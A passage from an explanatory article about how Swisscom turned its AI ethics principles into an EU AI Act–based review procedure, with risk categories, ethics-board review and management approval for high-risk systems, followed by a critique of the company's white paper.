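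Others in the same issue made similar points. According to Netzwoche's *Eine verantwortungsvolle KI-Nutzung braucht mehr als nur Vertrauen* (2026), Christina Meyer, the head of digital ethics at Swiss Post, finds it harder to apply principles in everyday projects than to write them. Petar Tsankov, who runs the AI testing company LatticeFlow AI, writes that few companies can prove that their systems follow the companies' own rules. Tsankov sells such proof, but the Act does require providers of high-risk systems to be able to show the authorities that they comply.

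Swisscom has turned its principles into a fixed procedure. If one of its departments wanted software to rank job applicants, the company would first use the Act's definitions to establish whether the software was an AI system or a general-purpose model, and whether Swisscom was the provider or the deployer. It would then use the Act's criteria, and some of its own, to place the project in one of five categories: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk, minimal-risk or general-purpose model.

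The ranking software would count as high-risk, so reviewers would examine it in detail for accountability, compliance, transparency, quality, safety and fairness. The ethics board helps review fairness. A committee of top management then has to approve the system. In the procedure Diethelm described in 2020, a case reached management only if the team rejected the board's recommendation, but now every high-risk system does. A spam filter would pass without any AI-specific requirements. Swisscom expects most of its systems to fall into the two lower risk categories, which keeps the effort manageable, and it says a small company may need only a few guidelines and controls.

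The procedure fills several of the gaps in Diethelm's advice. Swisscom also recommends that companies find out where they already use AI, in effect an inventory. But companies still need to ask Diethelm's first question, because Swisscom tells them to start with a clear business case, such as lower costs, happier customers or new revenue, and the care home's talking companion could easily meet that requirement.

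The white paper doesn't show how well the procedure works. It promotes Swisscom's consulting services and doesn't report how many projects the reviews have changed or stopped, so Diethelm's remark about fine documents applies to it too. Other companies shouldn't simply adopt the procedure either. Diethelm wrote in 2020 that copying another company's committees would be a mistake, because a board has to suit the company's culture and people. The white paper also lists a quality-management system and keeping documents for ten years among the duties of deployers, although the Act requires these of providers. A Swiss employer that relied on the list would take on a lot of work that the law doesn't require of it.
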